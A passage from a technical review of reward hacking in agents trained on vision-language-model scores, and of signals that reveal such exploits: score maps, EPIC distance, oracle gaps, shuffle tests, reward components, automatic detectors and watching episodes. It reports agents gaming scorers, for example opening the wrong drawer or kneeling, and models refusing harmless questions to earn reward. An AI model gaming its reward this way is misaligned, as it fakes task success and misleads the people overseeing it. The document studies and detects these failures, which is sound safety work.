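Tan and colleagues report a larger effect on real robots. Across three tasks, average success was 85.0 percent with their full method and 41.3 percent without potential-based shaping. They write that agents trained without it reached "good-enough" states and stagnated, which is consistent with loitering. Changes to the scorer mattered less. Success was 63.2 percent without a demonstration to adapt the scorer to the task, and between 62.5 and 70.0 percent when the scorer used one way of estimating progress instead of averaging three. The reward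 used without shaping was presumably the plain change in progress that they criticize. If so, the agents may also have lost the reward for completion, in which case the missing shaping would not explain the whole drop.

A third experiment shows a limit of any reward based on scoring single states. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a toy task in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. A score based only on position must return to its starting value after a full lap, so it can't rise at every step. Agents rewarded with a position score failed, but agents learned the task with a second network that compared the current image with an earlier one and gave 1 for progress, −1 for regress and 0 when unsure.

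This network's outputs don't have to sum to zero around a loop, so it can reward an agent for every lap. Laps were the goal of this task, but in another task the same property could reward an agent for going in circles, as in the bicycle example.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward in Minecraft, with the same vision-language model providing the preferences.

| Task | Score for each state | Score for each state plus comparison with an earlier one |
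|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% |

These results come from the best saved versions from three training runs, so they could hide exploits that appeared late in training, as with RoboCLIP. The comparison also added a separately trained network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how a score is converted into reward. When the researchers instead subtracted one state's score from another's, agents did worse than with that network.

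Errors in the scores may explain this. In the lid example, steady progress over 60 steps would raise the score by 0.002 per step. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two consecutive scores has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.014, which is seven times the progress made in one step.

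## Which signals have revealed that an agent was exploiting its scorer?

Reward alone can't reveal an exploit, because it rises whether the agent is learning the task or a behaviour that the scorer misjudges. Researchers have found exploits by comparing the score with other evidence, such as the simulator's record of a drawer's position, a person's judgement of a video or another model's score. Some comparisons are possible before training, and others only during or after it. Most require some knowledge of whether the agent really succeeded, which the scorer was meant to replace. But a check may need that knowledge for only a few hundred attempts, while training needs a reward for every attempt.

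### Mapping the score before training

The simplest check is to score simulator states whose correct ranking the developer already knows. Rocamonde and colleagues did this for two toy problems. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, they plotted the CLIP score against the pole's angle, and it peaked when the pole was upright. In MountainCar, they plotted the score against the car's position and found the irregular slope described in section 1. The slope became smooth with realistic textures and goal-baseline regularization.

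A score map can show wrong states that score too high and regions where the score is flat. The Stanford students could map their whole grid world this way. This is impossible for a robot arm, because seven joints with ten positions each give ten million configurations, before counting any objects. A developer has to pick a few lines through this space, and these may miss the exploit.

The students used such lines to test Gemma. They correlated its score with true distance separately for each direction, and the arm later went wrong along the direction where the correlation was negative. A single correlation over random positions would have shown that the scores were poor, but not where the agent would end up. Testing each direction requires true coordinates and a guess about which directions matter.

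Accuracy is also more informative when researchers calculate it separately for each type of failure. This exposed Robometer's weakness on wrong-object failures in the drawer task. Luo and colleagues also did this calculation for their second initial policy, using attempts from before and after training. The AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures was 0.813 across all failures but 0.372 for wrong-object failures alone. This means that when a success was paired with an attempt on the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked the wrong-drawer attempt higher about 63 percent of the time. To do this calculation, researchers must first think of the failure type and then label every attempt in the sample.

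A developer who can't list the failures in advance can search for them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that generates imaginary behaviour with the highest possible learned reward and asks for a label before any agent acts on that reward. In the paper's two-dimensional navigation test, reward models trained with other methods wrongly rated continuing up and to the right, past the goal, as good. The search exposed errors of this kind, and the new labels reduced the share of neutral or unsafe states that the model classified as good.

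Searching for inputs that score highly resembles training more than testing on random recordings does, because training is also a search for high scores. With camera images, though, the search would have to produce scenes that a robot could bring about. Otherwise it might find only strange images that score well but never occur.

### What does EPIC distance measure?

EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) summarizes in one number how much two reward functions differ, without training an agent. It first converts each reward into a standard form:

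$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

Capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The conversion removes any potential-based shaping, so two rewards that differ only in shaping get the same standard form. With $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation between the two standard forms, the distance is

$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

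It is 0 when the rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

The calculation is simpler for a task with a goal state. The true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, and the CLIP score also depends only on the state reached. Two of the added terms then cancel, and the remaining one is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect the correlation. Rocamonde and colleagues could therefore correlate the raw scores with the true rewards:

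$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;(m_1-m_0)}{\sigma}$$

Here $p$ is the share of goal states in the sample, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of goal and non-goal states, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all scores. The distance is small if the scorer separates goal states from the rest.

But an agent can still exploit a scorer that separates images well on average. In an invented example, 30 percent of images show a kneeling humanoid. These score 0.30 on average and the others 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group.

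| Scorer | EPIC distance | Highest-scoring behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.20 | Kneeling |
| More noise (standard deviation 0.025) | 0.25 | Kneeling |
| One odd pose, in 1% of images, averages 0.35 | 0.25 | The odd pose |

The last two scorers have the same distance, but only one of them rewards an agent for abandoning the task.

For the real humanoid, an author labelled images as kneeling or not kneeling. The EPIC distance improved smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of CLIP's size, but success in training jumped from 0 to 100 percent with the largest model (section 2). Rocamonde and colleagues found EPIC distance a useful guide to reward quality, but it didn't show which model would be good enough.

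One possible reason is that the best policy can change abruptly. If some wrong pose scores 0.30 and kneeling rises from 0.29 to 0.31, the distance hardly changes, but kneeling becomes the better choice. The choice of images may also have played a part, because they came from saved versions of an agent trained with the largest model and might not include poses that the smaller models favoured. The researchers tested neither explanation, and the smaller models may instead have given a signal too weak to learn from.

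### Comparing perceived and true success during training

The most direct way to detect an exploit is to plot success as judged by the scorer against true success. This exposed the agent that collected more and more reward for a nut it never put on the peg. The plot requires a measure of true success, which a person can provide by occasionally labelling a sample of attempts.

The sample of labelled attempts can be small if the exploit is blatant. If a scorer reports 90 percent success and the true rate is 10 percent, 20 labelled attempts are enough to reveal the gap. The drawer exploit would have been harder to find, because Robometer training raised wrong-object failures from 14 to 25 percent of attempts. With 50 labelled attempts before training and 50 after, the standard error of that difference is about 8 percentage points, so an 11-point rise could easily be noise. With the 512 attempts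 that Luo and colleagues used, the standard error is about 2.5 points.

Averages may also fail to show a partial exploit. Luo and colleagues trained two sets of agents from the second initial policy, one on Robometer's scores and the other on true completion, then scored both with Robometer.

| Change after training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on true completion |
|---|---|---|
| Average Robometer score | +0.061 | +0.056 |
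| Success | +8.4 points | +13.3 points |
| Wrong-object failures | +3.8 points | −1.6 points |

Average score and success rose in both columns, but only the last row shows that one set of agents also learned to open the wrong drawer more often.

Even that row omits some attempts that opened the wrong drawer, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Starting from the first initial policy, Robometer training increased the share of wrong-object failures by 10.9 points, but it increased the share of all attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 15.7 points.

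### Reward and oracle

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures of the gap between reward and true performance. The models in its experiments answer questions about images and don't act in an environment, so their error rates are weak evidence about robots, but the measures could work for robots too.

In the main task, Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Simple automatic rules provided the training reward. A much larger Qwen3-VL model, called the oracle, judged the outputs and compared them with outputs from before reinforcement learning.

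| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking rate | Share of outputs that the oracle classifies as reward hacking |
| Newly rewarded failure rate | The same share, counting only outputs that earned more reward than the earlier ones |
| Reward–oracle gap | Average change in quality since before reinforcement learning, as scored by the oracle from 0 to 10 |
| Worse rate | Share of outputs that the oracle scores lower than the earlier ones |

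The third measure is, in symbols,

$$\text{gap}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(s_i^{\text{after}}-s_i^{\text{before}}\bigr)$$

where $s_i$ is the oracle's score for question $i$. Despite its name, it doesn't contain the reward, so it reveals an exploit only alongside the reward curve. With a reward that considered only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals, the smallest model's reward rose while the gap fell to −0.98. The oracle classified 42.6 percent of its outputs as reward hacking.

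The share of outputs that got worse can reveal damage that the average change does not show. When the reward also checked outputs against reference answers, the 32-billion-parameter model improved by 0.22 on average, but 26.4 percent of its outputs got worse.

The newly rewarded failure rate is often higher than the overall hacking rate, and Yao and colleagues conclude from this that training creates failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that. A model might refuse a harmless question both before and after training, but phrase the second refusal in a way that earns more reward. That refusal would count as newly rewarded even though the model was already failing. A count of new failures would also have to require that the earlier output was acceptable.

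For a robot, the measure would be the share of exploits among attempts that score higher than the initial policy's attempts from the same starting positions. A person would have to label only those higher-scoring attempts. A developer should still sample the rest, since the initial policy may already have been exploiting the scorer.

### Does a second scorer help?

The oracle in these experiments is a second scorer, so it can also be wrong. It belongs to the same model family as the models it judged, so they could share blind spots. It also stops being an independent check once it supplies the reward. In a separate task with charts, the researchers used the same model as a judge during training. This reduced hacking compared with a reward that only checked outputs against reference answers, but confirming that improvement requires a different measure.

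In the drawer task, comparing Robometer with RoboReward-8B would not have exposed the exploit, because both made the same error. This isn't very surprising, since both started from Qwen3-VL models.

A second scorer is more likely to help if it receives different information, such as an image from another camera. A side view would have shown a gap between the gripper and the sphere for most positions in the corridor where the Stanford arm stopped. But none of the documented exploits seems to have been discovered through disagreement between two scorers. Disagreement doesn't identify which scorer is wrong, so someone still has to inspect the attempts.

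### Changing the input and watching the score

Another way to test a model without measuring success is to change its input in a way that should change its answer. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, did this while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The signal was the share of answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. A model that guessed among the five options after shuffling would keep about 20 percent of its answers.

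The share of answers unaffected by changes to the order of events stayed around 0.75 to 0.78 at first, then rose to about 0.91. Most of the rise occurred between training steps 16 and 24, with almost the same curve for two random seeds. Xu concludes that the model learned to answer without using the order of events. But the share was already about three quarters at the start, so many of the questions may not have depended on the order.

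Xu added a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. When the penalty began before the rise, the share fell to 0.60 after 50 steps, but when it began afterwards, the share stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88. The result comes from one model that was not an acting agent, but it suggests that a late check can make an exploit harder to undo.

A developer can test a scorer in the same way, by scoring one recording under instructions that name different drawers. The score should be highest for the drawer the robot opened. The test needs no success labels if the expected effect of the change is obvious. It can't detect errors that the change doesn't affect, so a scorer that passes might still misjudge depth.

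### Reward components that stop moving together

When a reward is the sum of several parts, logging each part separately can show which one the agent is collecting. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for the key-and-door task from section 6, where an agent walked in circles because every step forward earned a bonus.

| Episodes of training | Steps forward | Key and door | Goal | Total |
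|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 1,500 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.04 |

The reward components show that the agent is walking more and doing less of everything else, even though the total looks like steady progress. In normal learning, we would also expect the bonus for walking to rise first, but the other components should rise after it.

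This signal takes almost no extra effort and doesn't need a separate success test, but it works only if at least one component measures something the exploit doesn't improve. In the faulty drawer function in section 6, both components depended on the gripper's position, so they would rise together while the drawer stayed shut. The signal isn't available for a CLIP score, which has no components to compare. In the real key-and-door case, researchers noticed the exploit because reward was high while success was low, which they could see only because they also measured success.

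### Six detectors in 15 environments

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma combined several signals into an automatic alarm. The first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (July 2025), covers five learning algorithms and 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them.

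There are six detectors, one for each category of hacking. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of hacking episodes that raised an alarm.

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| Reward tampering | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| Proxy optimization | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| Objective misalignment | 77.6% | 81.2% |
| Exploitation patterns | 75.1% | 79.8% |
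| Wireheading | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| Overall | 78.4% | 81.7% |

These figures imply that about 6 percent of honest episodes also raised an alarm. That false alarm rate is tolerable when a fifth of all episodes involve hacking, but if only 2 percent did and the detectors worked equally well, about four in five alarms would be false.

Two of the six detectors need the true reward, and the researchers list the need for a well-defined true objective as a limitation of their system. A developer who uses a pretrained scorer because nobody has written a success test therefore could not run the whole system. The study also doesn't describe any environment in which a pretrained model supplied the reward, so it is unclear how well the detectors would work on the exploits in the earlier sections.

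The study includes about 13,000 more episodes, but the detectors supplied their labels, so they can't be used to test the detectors. The January 2026 revision presents the method as a stress test that makes controlled changes to an evaluator's input. But its abstract gives the same precision and recall as the earlier version, for the same 2,156 episodes, so it's hard to tell what the figures measure.

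The study reported that hacking appeared gradually in 67 percent of cases, suddenly in 24 percent and intermittently in 9 percent. Sudden cases developed within 10 to 20 episodes. Someone who checks an agent only every few hundred episodes could discover the sudden cases late and miss the intermittent ones completely.

### Watching the trained agent

Many of the best-documented exploits came to light because someone looked at what the agent was doing. In NetHack, the environment's own success signal was wrong, so only an inspection of the agent's play revealed the hallucination trick. Watching doesn't require a written definition of success, but it takes time. If an exploit occurs in a fraction $f$ of episodes, the number of random episodes needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

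$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

If an exploit occurs in a quarter of episodes, watching 11 random episodes gives at least a 95% chance of seeing it, but if it occurs in one in a hundred, that takes 299. The highest-scoring episodes are worth watching first, because training reinforces a false positive only if it scores well. The viewer also needs to see the scene clearly, which people couldn't do in the 2017 experiment with the robot hand.

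Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, tested whether a model could watch videos and notice undesirable behaviour. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, mostly by moving a hand-held grabber like a robot's gripper. From these they built 114 test cases, each with an instruction, two videos showing the same undesirable behaviour and one satisfactory video. In one case, the undesirable behaviour is dripping sauce from a spoon onto the counter. The faulty videos still show the stated goal being reached, so by the test in section 1 the problem is mostly an incomplete instruction. A model that notices such faults could still help find exploits.

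GPT-4V, as it was in January 2024, received up to 30 frames of each video and listed anything it judged undesirable. In the videos with faults, it found 69 percent of the faults that people had listed, and 62 percent of its criticisms were valid. In the satisfactory videos, nearly all its criticisms described events that had not happened. It criticized 93 percent of the faulty videos and 94 percent of the satisfactory ones, so the presence of a criticism did not indicate whether a video was faulty.

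The main weakness was in perceiving what happened in the videos. When GPT-4 received a person's written description of each video, it identified and explained the undesirable behaviour in 110 of 114 cases, though the writer had already picked out the relevant events. In another test, people told GPT-4V which events in its criticisms had not occurred.

| | GPT-4V alone | With corrections from people |
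|---|---|---|
| Listed faults found | 69% | 63% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 62% | 98% |
| Satisfactory videos accepted | 6% | 98% |
| Faulty videos criticized | 93% | 78% |

The corrected critic would be valuable, but it depends on accurate information about what happened in the video. Guan and colleagues suggest getting this information from specialized vision models, depth maps or touch sensors, but did not test how well these would work.

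GPT-4V was better at comparisons. It preferred a satisfactory video to a faulty one 96 percent of the time, but when both were satisfactory or both were faulty, it always reported a difference that wasn't there. A developer could use it to compare a trained agent's attempt with a demonstration known to be good, though a preference for the demonstration would not prove that the attempt was faulty.

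These results come from a model that is now outdated. The 2026 models that Chen tested judge many robot attempts correctly, but the test only asked whether a task was done, and a model can answer that well without noticing spilled sauce. The test also used recorded behaviour, and an agent trained to satisfy one of these newer models could learn to exploit it too.

### Looking at where attempts end

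A plot of final states can reveal a pattern that is hard to notice in separate videos. The Stanford students found the corridor along the camera's line of sight this way. If $\mathbf e$ is the error in the gripper's final position, $\mathbf c$ is a unit vector along that line and $\mathbf u$ is one at right angles to it, a simple measure of such a corridor is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf c\cdot\mathbf e)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf e)}$$

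A value far above 1 means that the errors spread mainly towards and away from the camera. The measure requires true positions but no success or failure labels.

Developers can also reduce labelling work by clustering the final states and watching a few episodes from each cluster. A cluster alone is not evidence of an exploit, since a competent arm also ends many attempts in similar places. The method will also miss exploits that don't affect the final position. For example, the NetHack agent could stand beside a monster almost anywhere on the first level.

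| Signal | When | Cost | Is true success needed? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score map | Before | Scoring chosen states | Yes, for those states | States outside the map |
| Correlation by direction | Before | True coordinates | Yes, as true distance | Directions nobody tests |
| EPIC distance | Before | A set of labelled states | Yes | Rare states with very high scores |
| Accuracy by failure type | Before | Hundreds of labelled attempts | Yes | Failures nobody has named or the policy doesn't yet produce |
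| Search for high-scoring behaviour | Before | Generating plausible states and labelling them | Yes, for the states found | Behaviour the search can't generate |
| Perceived against true success | During | Success tests or regular labelling | Yes | Exploits that grow along with success |
| Second scorer | During | More model calls | No, but someone must settle disagreements | Errors both scorers share |
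| Changed input | Before or during | More model calls | No, if the correct effect is obvious | Errors the change doesn't affect |
| Separate reward components | During | Almost nothing | No | Exploits that raise every component |
| Watching episodes | During or after | A person's time | The viewer supplies it | Rare exploits and misleading views |
| Model as critic | During or after | Model calls and checks on its claims | Yes, to remove invented faults | Faults it can't see |
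| Clusters of final states | After | True positions | No, but someone must interpret the clusters | Exploits with ordinary final positions |
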